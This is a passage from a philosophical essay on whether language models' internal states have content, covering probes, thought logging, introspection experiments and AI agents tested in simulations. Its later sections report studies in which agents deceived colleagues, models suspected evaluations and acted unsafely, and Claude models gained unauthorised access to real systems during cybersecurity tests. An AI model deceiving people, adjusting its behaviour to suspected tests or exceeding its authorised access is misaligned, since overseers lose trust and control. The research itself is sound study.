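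The evidence here covers both information and use, and the pictures show that the feature does not depend on a particular string of letters. But Chalmers lists several weaknesses in the wider study. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did much of the interpreting. Only a little over half of London's 32 boroughs had their own features. A feature for sycophancy was active when the model flattered people, but one can flatter people without having the concept of sycophancy. That feature may therefore indicate how the model is behaving without representing anything.

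Other bridges can activate the Golden Gate feature, which raises Fodor's disjunction problem again. The feature could represent the Golden Gate Bridge and sometimes be wrong, or represent a broader category of famous suspension bridges and be right. Harding's third condition suggests an experiment in which researchers show the model a picture of another bridge that activates the feature, turn the feature down, and check whether the model's description of the picture improves. If it does, the feature was misrepresenting the picture. Amplifying the feature cannot distinguish the two possibilities, because a feature that represents the broader category might also make the model talk about the Golden Gate Bridge, the category's most famous member.

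### Maps of places and dates

Some researchers look for a whole structure inside a model instead of a single state. Iwan Williams (2025) reviews several examples in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* Gurnee and Tegmark trained linear probes on the activations of LLaMA-2 and Pythia, and used them to estimate the location of a place or the date of an event mentioned in the text. The activations for events were in chronological order along a certain direction. Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in BERT and two similar models with a standard three-dimensional map of colours, and found a modest but statistically significant match.

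These are *structural correspondences*, in which relations among the model's states mirror relations among things in the world. As Newman's objection showed, such matches are easy to find, and Williams does not think that one is enough for representation. He says a match could mislead because it is a coincidence, or because the model is relying on some other structure that happens to resemble the world. For example, "turquoise" and "navy" occur in particular kinds of sentence, and the statistics of colour words may themselves have roughly the shape of colour space. Testing a probe on new places or colours helps to rule out coincidence, but it doesn't help to rule out reliance on another structure.

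Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that finding the same structure in many models supports the view that the models represent the world. For a large set of inputs, they measured how similar each pair was in one model's activations, then did the same with another model. As models got larger and better, these patterns of similarity became more alike, even between text models and image models. To explain this, they proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, the idea that models converge because they are all approximating the structure of a single reality.

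Landau and Keren reply that agreement between models does not show what any of them represents. If two models respond alike to dogs, and to horses seen in bad light, we still don't know whether either has a state that means *dog*. They also cite a 2026 paper in which Gröger and colleagues proved that larger models provide more opportunities for accidental correlations. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, although some more local ones remained.

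Landau and Keren are right about content. Still, the surviving agreement makes coincidence a poor explanation, and a match between models of text and models of images is hard to attribute to quirks of text. But the agreement may only show that the world has shaped both the text and the images. A tree's rings and a lake's sediment can both record the same drought, and the match is no evidence that either has thoughts about the weather. Landau and Keren ask for a different kind of evidence, showing which states carry content and how those states contribute to the model's successes and failures.

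### Which structure explains success?

Williams, like Shea, holds that a structural correspondence can give a system's states content only if the system *exploits* it, and he divides exploitation into two requirements.

The first is that processing inside the model must be sensitive to the relations in question. Neurons might differ slightly in colour, and the pattern of colours might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to a neuron's colour. Merullo and colleagues found evidence of this sensitivity in language models. When a model answers that the capital of Poland is Warsaw, one stage of the computation adds a particular list of numbers to the activations. When the researchers added the same list while the model was processing other countries, it moved the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu", though in 37 per cent of cases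 it had no effect.

The second requirement is that the match with the world helps explain why the model succeeds. Distances between states in a frog's brain might match distances between asteroids in another galaxy by chance, but that would not explain how the frog catches prey. In a relevant experiment, Chen and colleagues used probes to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Pushing the activations towards the true coordinates helped slightly.

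Williams thinks this is suggestive but incomplete, because Chen and colleagues did not test the rival structure, which is how often names occur together. "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". He proposes adjusting a model's activations to fit the real capitals more closely, and separately to fit the most frequent pairs. The change that improved performance more would show which structure the model was using.

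This test requires knowing what counts as good performance. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that still answers "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams determines a model's task by looking at how it was trained. Like Coelho Mollo and Millière, he thinks a model may have the task of getting the facts right if its developers trained it on people's ratings, but not if it learned only to predict text.

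This probably makes the difference between the two kinds of training too sharp. Raters can be fooled, and Williams allows that a model trained only to predict could use a representation of the world to do it. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the real capitals and then introduce mistakes. Othello-GPT is a partial example, since it only had to predict moves and did so using a representation of the board. So Williams gives good reasons to think that a text-only model could have states that are about the real world because of their structure. None of the experiments he reviews shows that one does, although his comparison would be a fair test.

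### Does training count as the needed history?

If content depends on history, a language model's internal states can have content only if training is the right kind of history. Landau and Keren observe that a theory that appeals to biological evolution alone is hard to apply to language models. On a strict version of such a theory, however well Othello-GPT plays, its internal states have no content, just as Swampman's have none on his first day.

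Of the historical theories, Shea's most easily allows for representation in language models, because training is a kind of learning from feedback that strengthens whatever helped produce the rewarded output. Dretske also let learning give states their functions. Millikan's account of how new states get functions from the mechanisms that produce them could be extended to training, with the designers' purposes in place of natural selection. How to extend Neander's theory is less clear, because it explains functions by the selection of ancestors, whereas training mostly adjusts a single network. Harding does mention a kind of selection among models, in which developers abandon the less successful ones.

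Fodor's conditions, inferential role and interpretation do not require a history, so on those theories it does not matter whether training counts as one.

Theorists who accept that training can give a model's internal states a function still have to decide whether learning from a prompt can do so too. A user can explain the rules of an invented game in a prompt, and the model may then play it passably, though none of its weights have changed. Harding leaves open whether this kind of learning counts. If it doesn't, the model's states could guide it successfully through the game without being about the game at all, which is hard to accept. If it does, the content of those states can depend on a single conversation as well as on months of training.

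## Can an AI system's beliefs and goals be read from its workings?

Suppose researchers could tell exactly which concepts were active in a language model at every moment, and found *kill* and *humans* among them. Chalmers points out that the model could be representing *kill humans* or *don't kill humans*. Even if they knew the whole proposition, they would also need to know the model's attitude to it. If a bank's model represents the proposition that people from a certain group don't get loans, the bank would want to know whether the model believes this, supposes it for the sake of argument, or has it as a goal.

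Chalmers therefore sets researchers the task of *thought logging*. A thought logger would take in the facts about an AI system's computations, with any relevant facts about its surroundings, and list the system's propositional attitudes as they change. A log for a chess program, adapted from his example, might contain these entries:

- Goal: to win this game.
- Judgement, with credence 0.8: moving the queen to f8 will win.
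- Goal: to move the queen to f8.
- Action: queen to f8.

A *credence* is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. The entries explain the move, but a list of the concepts *win*, *queen* and *f8* would not. Chalmers also wants a log to show which attitudes led to which others, and what mechanism produced each.

A complete log would never end, because anyone who believes that Paris is in France is also disposed to agree that it is in France or Peru, in France or Chile, and so on. Chalmers suggests logging only the attitudes that are active at the time, or the most significant ones. This restriction also helps because a list of everything a network is disposed to agree with would not distinguish a network that has stored a claim from one that has to work it out when asked and might sometimes fail.

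### What existing methods can log

Probes can detect some whole propositions. Chalmers describes work by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find people's names in a network's activations and another to find countries. A third probe detected which name the network had bound to which country. Together, the probes could produce entries such as *Greg lives in Italy*. A list of concepts alone would not show who lives where. But the researchers had to choose the kind of proposition in advance. A sparse autoencoder doesn't require that choice and could run alongside a model to log its active features, but it doesn't show how those features combine.

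Researchers can also learn little about goals from these methods. Chalmers notes that probes apply to belief-like states and that it isn't obvious how to extend them to goals. Beliefs and goals should differ in their effects. He allows that even a thermostat represents the current temperature and aims at another. Raising its representation of the current temperature makes the heating go off sooner, while raising the target by the same amount keeps the heating on longer. Researchers could tell beliefs from goals in a network by intervening in the same way, provided that they had already found the right states.

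Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This *chain of thought* needs interpreting, even though it looks like a plain log of the model's reasoning. Chalmers cites Turpin and colleagues (2023), who found that it often gives false reasons for a model's answers. It may also leave out important attitudes.

### When content depends on the surroundings

If engineers on Twin Earth trained a network with exactly the same weights as a network on Earth, the two would perform the same computations, but an externalist would say that one has beliefs about H2O and the other about XYZ. A thought logger that uses only internal facts would have to produce the same log for both. Chalmers offers three responses.

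One is to give the logger facts about the surroundings as well. He admits that it is unclear in advance how to specify these facts, and that some may be unknown. This need not matter much for ordinary words. When a researcher on Earth writes "water" in the log of a model trained on Earth's text, she names the right liquid even if she knows no chemistry, because her word and the words in the training text come from the same community. The Othello network is a harder case, because researchers had every game it trained on but it was still unclear whether its states were about discs or lists of moves. More facts about the surroundings would not have settled this without a theory of content to apply to them.

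Another response is to log only narrow content, which Chalmers thinks may be enough for many purposes. It should be enough to predict what a system will print or which move it will make, since the two networks produce the same outputs from the same inputs. But narrow content is hard to write down. The word "water" in an English log already refers to H2O, so an entry that uses it records wide content. We also couldn't tell from a log of narrow content which of a system's beliefs were false.

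Chalmers's remaining suggestion is to replace words like "water" with descriptions, such as "the clear liquid around here", which he thinks usually loses little explanatory power. But if a log of the student Luke's beliefs replaced "Peano" with "the man who proved arithmetic incomplete", it would misreport a belief about Peano as one about Gödel. This does little harm if we only want to predict what Luke will write next, but misreporting a goal could do more. Suppose an agent is trying to pay a certain supplier, but everything it has stored about that supplier fits another firm better. A log that replaced the supplier's name with a description based on that information would misreport whom the agent was trying to pay.

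Wide content is therefore a manageable problem for most entries. People who interpret an AI system usually share its language and much of its history, and they can use names where descriptions would mislead.

### More than one log for the same system

*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, raises the more basic problem that several incompatible sets of beliefs and goals may make equally good sense of a system's behaviour and internal organisation. If they do, and interpretationism is true, a thought logger has no unique sequence of beliefs and goals to recover, and its output depends partly on choices its designers made beforehand. The abstract concludes that we must either reject interpretationism or justify constraints on rationality or behaviour strict enough to leave only one interpretation.

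A little arithmetic shows how interpretations can compete. Suppose the chess program chooses whichever move has the highest expected value, where its opponent may miss a threat or see it:

value of a move = P(misses) × U(move, misses) + P(sees) × U(move, sees).

P is the program's credence and U is how much it values the result. In one log, its credence is 0.8 that the opponent will miss the threat and 0.2 that he will see it. In another, the credences are 0.4 and 0.6, but every result in which he misses the threat has twice the value it has in the first log, and every result in which he sees it has a third. The product of P and U is the same for each result in both logs, so the predicted choice among any set of moves is also the same.

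The second log attributes strange tastes to the program. If the program values all wins equally in the first log, then in the second it values a win over an opponent who missed the threat six times as highly as a win over one who saw it. We could exclude the second log by requiring that the value of a win not depend on what the opponent noticed. The abstract calls for this sort of constraint, but it needs a justification, since some people do care how they win.

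Looking inside the program may help. If a state that guides its choices rises and falls with how often opponents actually miss threats, and its current value is 0.8, that favours the first log. This assumes that the interpreter may use internal evidence, as Lewis's may. But rejecting interpretationism would not guarantee a unique log, because teleosemantic theories still disagree about what the frog's state represents.

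Some of the remaining indeterminacy would be harmless. For example, permuting what the log's words refer to would not change the predicted actions. It would be much more serious if two logs fitted everything a system had done so far but predicted different actions in a new situation.

### From one environment to another

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out when this can happen. They assume an agent acts as if it had a causal model of its environment and chose the decision with the highest expected utility under that model. A *belief* is any probability that follows from the model. An agent is *grounded* in an environment if its model gives the right probabilities for the effects of every decision there. It is *weakly predictable* in a new situation if an observer can rule out at least one decision, and *strongly predictable* if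 she can rule out all but one.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's recovery depends on both the treatment and the patient's blood pressure. Patients come in five equally common kinds, which nobody can tell apart directly. Doctors then want to use the AI for patients taking a drug that gives everyone good blood pressure. The table shows which treatments work for each kind of patient, and what two causal models imply about patients who take the drug.

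| Kind of patient | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | With the drug, on model 1 | With the drug, on model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | good | B only | B only | B only |
| 2 | poor | B only | neither | A only |
| 3 | poor | A only | B only | A only |
| 4 | good | A or B | A or B | A or B |
| 5 | poor | neither | B only | A only |

The models make the same predictions about everything that happens without the drug, where B cures 60 per cent of patients and A cures 40 per cent. So the AI prefers B, whichever model it has. With the drug, B cures 80 per cent and A 20 per cent according to model 1, but A cures 80 per cent and B 40 per cent according to model 2. An observer who had seen every decision and outcome without the drug could not tell which treatment the AI would choose with it.

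She would still know something, because the drug makes no difference to the 40 per cent of patients whose blood pressure was already good. B cures all of them and A cures half, which puts B ahead by 20 percentage points across all patients. For the other 60 per cent, the AI might expect either treatment to do better by any amount. So overall it could expect B to do anything from 40 points worse than A (20 − 60) to 80 points better (20 + 60). To rule out A, she would need the whole range to be above zero. If the cure rates among patients whose blood pressure was already good stayed the same, those patients would have to make up more than two-thirds of the total.

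The agent becomes more predictable if the new conditions were common in the old environment, or if observers can study it in several environments. But if the agent knows that something has changed but not how, Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer cannot rule out any decision. They also prove that behaviour can never show that an AI intends to be unfair in one standard sense, because whatever the AI does, it might believe that the outcome would have been just as good if the person had belonged to a different group.

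These results depend on the observer knowing what the agent is trying to achieve. If it pursues a goal that usually, but not always, coincides with recovery, the uncertainty grows. In one version of the example, 90 per cent of patients who recover count as successes by the AI's standard, and the range widens to between −64 and 82 points. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's goal relates to recovery, she can't infer anything about its preference from its behaviour.

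The mathematics also assumes that the agent's model has a variable for blood pressure. It measures our uncertainty about what the agent expects to happen, but leaves open whether the agent's states are about blood pressure or, say, the readings on a monitor. The limits it sets apply only to observers who rely on behaviour, so they are a good reason to look inside the system or ask it.

### Asking a model what it notices

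According to Burge's argument, someone who judges that she is thinking about dust must be thinking about dust. But a language model that prints "I am thinking about dust" may only be imitating how people describe their thoughts, so its report could be false. To check the report, researchers need to know what is going on inside the model, and one way to know is to produce the internal state themselves.

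*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments of this kind that Anthropic, Claude's developer, first published in October 2025. Lindsey recorded a Claude model's activations as it was about to answer the request "Tell me about dust", and subtracted its average activations for the same request about other words. This left a list of numbers associated with dust. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into its mind, asked whether it detected one, and added the numbers to its activations as it answered.

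Lindsey counts an answer as introspective only if it is accurate, depends on the state it describes, and does not rely on the model reading its own earlier words. The answer must also come from internal recognition of the state, not just from a tendency to say a word such as "dust". He does not claim to have shown directly that this last condition is met. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before naming the concept, and then named it correctly.

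Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best of the nine production models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials with the most effective settings. None of the nine reported an injected thought in 100 trials without one. The injections did not make the model answer yes to unrelated questions whose correct answer was no, so a general bias towards yes does not explain its reports. Lindsey also tested whether the model claimed to detect something only as a way to mention dust. He invited it to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, and it still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials. In one failed trial, after an injection of *ocean*, the model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm.

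In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. When asked, the model said the word was an accident. When he also planted *bread* in its activations before that point, the model accepted the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. It is less clear whether the model was wrong to claim the intention, since one could say that Lindsey had given it one.

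Later studies give stronger evidence that models can detect a planted concept than that they can name it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the first experiment with large open-source models. These models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably say what, and they tended to guess common, concrete things such as an apple. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found no false detections across a variety of prompts. Detection was strongest when models spoke in the assistant role their developers had trained them for, which suggests that this later training largely brings out the ability. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) reports that a model with seven billion weights was trained directly to report planted concepts and could also report some, such as *volcano*,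 that had not come up in that training.

A model that can detect that something is wrong, but not what, could give a useful warning but couldn't provide a record of what happened. Even a correct answer in these experiments, such as "dust", identifies only a concept and doesn't show whether the model believes or wants anything about dust.

### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported a way to read concepts that a model could put into words but has not. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5. Let h be the activations at one layer, and z the final activations at the same or a later point in the text. The researchers measured how small changes in h affect z and averaged the result over 1,000 texts:

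J = average of ∂z/∂h.

They then turned J × h into scores for the tokens, the same way the network does with its final activations. A high score for a token means that, across many contexts, activations like these tend to lead the model to output that token at some point.

When the prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, *spider* appeared among the high-scoring words, though it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the direction for *spider* with the one for *ant*, the answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 prompts that needed an unspoken step like this, such swaps produced the answer that fit the swapped-in word 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the model uses these states to work out its answers.

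The researchers also asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. They split the activations associated with each concept into the part that these word directions could capture and the rest. The first part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation in those activations. But when the researchers used it to replace the concept the model had chosen, the new concept was among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. This happened in 5 per cent of trials when they used the rest of the activations, adjusted to the same strength, and in 88 per cent when they used the word directions themselves. Most of what a model's activations carry about a concept therefore seems to have little direct influence on what the model reports.

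A model's reports can conflict with how it writes, which makes it harder to say what the model believes. The researchers gave it a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for *Spanish* and *French*. The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in that language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. A thought logger that relied on the model's reports would record a belief that the passage was in French, while one that relied on its writing would record a belief that it was in Spanish. It may be better to log which tasks each piece of information guides than to choose between the two.

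The method also has not solved the problem of how a model combines concepts such as *kill* and *humans*. The researchers acknowledge that a reading of *spider*, *legs* and *eight* does not show how the model has put them together. They found the words *secretly* and *trick* in a model trained to write malicious code. Finding them would be a good reason to investigate a model, but the words do not show whether it plans to trick someone or suspects that someone else plans to.

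### Do AI agents want anything?

All of this assumes that AI systems have beliefs and goals. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that *language agents* have both, on most theories of belief and desire. A language agent is a program built around a language model, with files that record its observations, plans and goals in ordinary sentences. Their main example is a group of agents that Park and colleagues (2023) placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose description gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their suggestions.

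On a dispositional theory, wanting something is roughly being disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and the agent acted in such ways. An interpretationist would find its many conversations hard to explain without attributing to it the goal of holding a party. Fodor required beliefs and desires to be internal states that can be true or false, that cause behaviour, and that mostly follow the generalisations of common-sense psychology. The sentences in the agent's memory seem to meet these conditions. Eric Schwitzgebel, however, holds that believing something partly consists of being disposed to have certain conscious experiences, so an agent without consciousness would be at most a borderline believer. Similarly, if wanting something requires being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that cannot feel pleasure wants nothing.

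A language agent's memory file is already something like a thought log, but it may be incomplete. Training can give the underlying language model tendencies that don't appear in the file but may affect what the agent does.

One objection is that such an agent's goals are borrowed from people. The researchers wrote the party into the agent's description, and if they had written a funeral instead, the agent would presumably have planned one. On this view the party was the researchers' goal, just as the temperature set on a thermostat is the householder's choice. The sentence that states the goal also gets its meaning from English speakers.

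However, an agent may really have a goal that it got from someone else. An employee can sincerely want to finish a project that her manager chose, and Burge's patient has beliefs about arthritis although their content depends on how other people use the word. The objection is stronger if it points out that the employee also has wants of her own, such as to be paid or treated decently, which explain why she took on the project and might lead her to refuse the next one. The Smallville agent seems to have had little of this kind. A model trained to refuse certain requests has somewhat more, since it may turn down a goal that a user gives it, though its developers chose what it refuses. The objection is therefore a fairly strong reason to doubt that the Smallville agent itself wanted a party, but a weaker reason to deny that any AI agent could want anything.

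Chalmers avoids this dispute by applying thought logging to *generalised* attitudes, which include the thermostat's and do not require a mind. These attitudes are enough for predicting what a system will do, but not for theories on which a being's life goes well to the extent that it gets what it wants. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents can be well or badly off on these theories. But if nothing determines what an agent wants, then nothing determines what would be good for it, and if its goals belong only to the people who set them, then nothing would be good for it.

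## What is an AI system thinking about when it is tested in a simulation?

The Smallville agent invited every resident to its party, but the residents were programs and the town was a record in a computer. Developers often put AI agents in invented surroundings like these, which makes the agents real counterparts of the brain in a vat. The purpose is usually to find out how an agent behaves before its actions can affect anyone. The agent may work for a made-up company, with colleagues who do not exist, on a computer system built for the test.

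### What an agent could tell apart

How much of the world does a simulator have to contain? Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, point out that nobody needs to simulate the quantum physics of the whole planet to test a simple robot. The simulator only has to reproduce the relation between what the agent does and what it receives in return, which they call the *interface*. If a₀, …, aₜ are the agent's actions and y₀, …, yₜ are the outcomes, the interface gives the probability

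P(y₀, …, yₜ | a₀, …, aₜ)

for every sequence of actions and outcomes. A *world model*, in their sense, is a mechanism that could produce these outcomes. It has a hidden state at each step. That state and the agent's action determine how likely each outcome is, and later actions cannot change earlier states. Two world models are indistinguishable to the agent if they generate the same interface. However intelligent the agent is, nothing it could try would reveal which of the two it was dealing with.

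Suppose an agent looks after a server, a computer that provides a service to other computers. Each minute it can check the server, restart it or wait. A check reports "up" or "down". A running server has a 10 per cent chance of failing before the next minute, and then stays down until the agent restarts it, which always works. In one simulator, half the failures come from overheating and half from a full disk. Another simulator records only whether the server is running.

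These simulators generate the same interface. Rosas and colleagues merge hidden states that have the same effects. Two states qualify if, for every action, they give each outcome the same probability and are equally likely to lead to each group of merged states. "Overheated" and "disk full" qualify because a check reports "down" in both cases and a restart fixes both. Merging them turns the first simulator into the second.

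The agent cannot see the hidden state, so it has to work from its own history. Let p be the probability that its next check would report "up". After a restart, p is 1. After a check that reports "up", p is 0.9, and each minute of waiting multiplies it by 0.9 again, so after two minutes it is 0.729. After a check that reports "down", p is 0 until the next restart. Any two histories that give the same p support the same predictions about everything that could happen later, whatever the agent does.

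Grouping histories this way gives the *ε-transducer*, the smallest world model that an agent could keep up to date from its history alone. In this example it has more states than the second simulator because it needs one for each value of p. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging the redundant states of any other model that relies only on the past produces the ε-transducer. An agent that predicts as well as possible will therefore end up tracking p, whether it started by imagining a hot processor or a line in a program.

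Rosas and colleagues cite work by Shai and colleagues (2025), who found a similar structure of beliefs in the activations of transformers, the kind of network used in most language models. If researchers found p in an agent's activations, they would know what it expected its checks to report, but not whether its state was about a server, a variable in the simulator or the word "down". The same question arose about discs and lists of moves in the Othello network. The ε-transducer limits only what an agent can learn *through the interface*. A language model also brings concepts from its training text, so it could believe that the server has overheated even if nothing in the test could confirm it.

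An agent's beliefs may be truer in one simulator than in another with the same interface. Rosas and colleagues show that some simulators can be made smaller still if their hidden states have "quasi-probabilities", which add up to one but can be negative. The outcomes still have the right probabilities, but nobody can trace what happened through a sequence of hidden states, because nothing can happen with a negative probability. Chalmers holds that a simulated object exists if some data structure plays its causal role. It is hard to find anything that plays the server's role in a simulator like this, though the agent would receive exactly the same reports.

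### "The payroll server is down"

Suppose a developer tests an agent by asking it to look after the computers of a company that doesn't exist. The agent reads the message "the payroll server is down" and starts looking for the fault. No experiment measures reference directly, so any claim about what the agent is thinking about comes from applying the arguments about brains in vats rather than from an experimental result.

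If the agent runs on a language model trained on human text, its situation resembles that of a person whose brain was recently put in a vat, because its words had a history before the test began. If those words inherit their reference from the people who wrote the training text, "payroll server" still refers to real payroll servers. Slow switching, in which words gradually come to refer to things in a new environment, is not a worry in a test that lasts an hour and leaves the model's weights unchanged.

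Whether the agent's belief is true then depends on what the developer built. If another language model makes up the replies that a computer would give, there is no server to be down, and the agent's belief is not true. But the developer might instead have installed real payroll software on a virtual machine, a computer that exists as a program on another computer, and then stopped it. Companies run many of their servers this way, so this is a real server, and it is down. The agent's belief is true, although it would be wrong to think that the staff won't get paid on Friday, because there are no staff. A simulated server can be a server more easily than a simulated hand can be a hand, because being a server depends on what a thing does.

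An agent trained from scratch inside the simulator is closer to lifelong envatment. For example, a network that has never processed human text might receive only numbers from the simulated company, including one that changes when the payroll server goes down. The network learns to restart the server when that number changes. Under the causal constraint, its internal state is not about the payroll servers of real companies, because the network has had no contact with them. The state might be about the simulated server, in which case it is usually accurate, or about the number itself. If the simulator only records "running" or "failed", there is little reason to prefer either interpretation.

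But engineers who knew about real servers built the simulator, whereas Putnam's machinery arose by chance. This difference doesn't matter on Kripke's account, because the network inherits no words from the engineers. It could matter on a teleosemantic theory that lets designers' purposes give a state its function. If the engineers trained the network so that it could later look after real servers, its state might already have the function of tracking those servers before it has dealt with any. The case that such an agent thinks only about its simulator is therefore weaker than Putnam's case about the brains.

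### People who do not exist

Names work differently from words like "server". Suppose the message about the server comes from "Helen Marsh, head of payroll", whom the developer made up. The agent is not thinking about any of the real people called Helen Marsh, just as Kripke's pupils probably have no belief about the neighbour who happens to be called George Smith. The agent's word "server" can refer to real servers even if there are none in the test, but the history of this use of "Helen Marsh" doesn't lead back to a real person.

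On the view that a name contributes only its bearer to a thought, the agent's thought that Helen Marsh wants a report by noon is incomplete, like Le Verrier's thoughts about Vulcan. On another view, the name refers to a character the developer invented. The agent is then thinking about something, but it mistakes the character for a woman who could be waiting for a report.

A thought that uses an invented name may also be about something real. *Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) describes a test in which AI agents exchange messages on behalf of invented employees, such as Alice and Bob. If one agent thinks that Alice's agent has refused a task, its thought is about another program and can be true. But its thought that Alice would rather resign than work with Bob cannot be true of anyone, because Alice does not exist. Researchers who log an agent's beliefs in such a test should record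 these two kinds of belief separately, even if the agent uses the same name in both.

### Do models notice?

Suspecting a test is different from thinking that one's surroundings are simulated. A trainee pilot can practise in a flight simulator, knowing that the runway is not real, without being tested. A learner taking a driving test knows that she is being assessed on a real road. Many studies of *evaluation awareness*, the signs that a model suspects a test, count both kinds of suspicion. The classifier in *Propensity Inference* (2026) checks whether a model suspects either an evaluation or an environment that is not genuine, and the rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026) counts remarks about a simulated environment as awareness of an evaluation.

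Taraz and colleagues separate the two more carefully. In their simulated company, four employees have their agents divide up some work, and a fifth agent acts for the manager. Two of the employees have privately refused to work with Bob because he has harassed them. Their agents have to explain their choice of task without revealing this, which gives the agents a reason to mislead. The researchers ran the scenario ten times with each of seven open-weight models, whose written reasoning they could read, for a total of 350 agents.

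A language model read each agent's reasoning, flagged 140 agents that might have stepped outside the fiction, and listed 3,768 sentences from them. A further check of each sentence in context kept only 1,417. Most of the rejected sentences correctly described the agent's situation within the story. For example, an agent that thinks its colleagues' messages come from AI assistants is right, because everybody in the fictional company has one.

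The researchers counted an agent as suspecting an evaluation if it treated the situation, the people or the data as constructed. They counted it as aware only of a simulation if it treated only the environment as simulated, usually after noticing that the clock moved forward each time it used a tool. There were 50 agents for each model.

| Model | Suspected an evaluation | Aware only of a simulation |
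|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 37 | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 9 | 2 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4 | 12 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3 | 0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2 | 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 1 | 3 |
| All 350 agents | 90 (26%) | 38 (11%) |

The two DeepSeek models account for most of the first column and the two GLM models for most of the second, so a single figure for awareness would hide a large difference between them. The first column is also mixed. Of its 90 agents, 73 reasoned about what the situation was for, 58 treated the people, the world or the data as made up, and 34 explicitly called it a test or something similar. Six of the nine Qwen agents are in this column only because they blamed an odd message or timestamp on the simulation, which is quite different from suspecting that someone is assessing them.

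Suspicion made little difference to honesty. Among agents representing the two employees who refused to work with Bob, 34 of the 41 that suspected an evaluation (83%) made false or misleading claims, compared with 66 of the 89 that showed no sign of suspecting one (74%). Most of this gap arises because the DeepSeek models were both more suspicious and more deceptive. Taraz and colleagues conclude that their data rule out a large effect but not a modest one.

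*SayDo* (2026), which tests models that control a simulated robot, reports lower rates of suspicion for most models and a different pattern of behaviour. In episodes with a dangerous task and visible reasoning, models seemed to suspect an evaluation 19 per cent of the time when they answered once, and 6 per cent of the time when they kept controlling the robot as new information came in. They rarely remarked that their surroundings were simulated, although the camera images did not look like photographs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of episodes when it suspected an evaluation and in 39 per cent when it did not. Suspicion may not have caused this difference, because some tasks may both look more like tests and be easier to refuse.

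All these figures depend on what models write down. A model can suspect that it is being tested without saying so, and several companies do not show their models' full reasoning. The classifiers also make mistakes. *Propensity Inference* checked its classifier by hand and found that every case the classifier had flagged in models other than Claude was wrong or ambiguous.

### Does "this is a constructed simulation" express a belief?

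One DeepSeek agent in the simulated company wrote, "This is a constructed simulation." It was right. Putnam's argument does not rule out this thought for an agent trained on human text, because the agent's situation resembles that of a brain recently put in a vat, whose words still refer to things outside the vat. On Chalmers's view, even an agent that had always lived in a simulator could have the thought if it had the concept of a simulation.

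It is less clear that the agent *believed* what it wrote. Models learn from text in which people discuss AI tests, so the sentence could be a familiar remark with no effect on anything else, or a possibility the agent was considering. Taraz and colleagues counted hedged remarks when the agent seemed to take them seriously, so some of their 90 agents may have considered the possibility without believing it.

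A belief should affect how an agent plans and how it interprets new information. By this standard, some of the best evidence comes from the agents that noticed the clock. One GLM agent worked out that each check moved the time forward by about five seconds, so four minutes would take about 48 checks. This calculation relied only on the agent's observation that the clock moved when it checked. Someone could believe the same about a strange clock in the real world, so the calculation is better evidence of a belief about the clock than of a belief about a simulation.

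An agent's unchanged behaviour is weak evidence that it lacks a belief, because an agent that wants to finish its task may do so whether or not it thinks its colleagues exist. In one robot episode from *SayDo*, the model wrote that it was in a simulated evaluation and that the correct behaviour might be to refuse. It then reasoned that the evaluation probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it. The suspicion played some part in its reasoning, even though it did what the operator had asked.

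Researchers could get stronger evidence by intervening on a model's activations. They could look for the direction that makes the model more likely to write "simulation", weaken it, and see whether the model starts to treat its colleagues as real or its actions as having consequences. If the model stopped writing that it was in a simulation but otherwise behaved the same, the statement was probably a habit. The same method might find a belief about a simulation in a model that never mentions one.

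### Taking real systems for simulated ones

A brain in a vat takes a simulated world for a real one. AI agents can also make the opposite mistake. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Claude models made it during tests of their ability to break into computer systems. Each model's prompt described its environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the models did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside company that helped run the tests. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had gained unauthorised access to real systems, which belonged to three organisations.

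Three models were involved, and they responded differently to signs that the systems were real:

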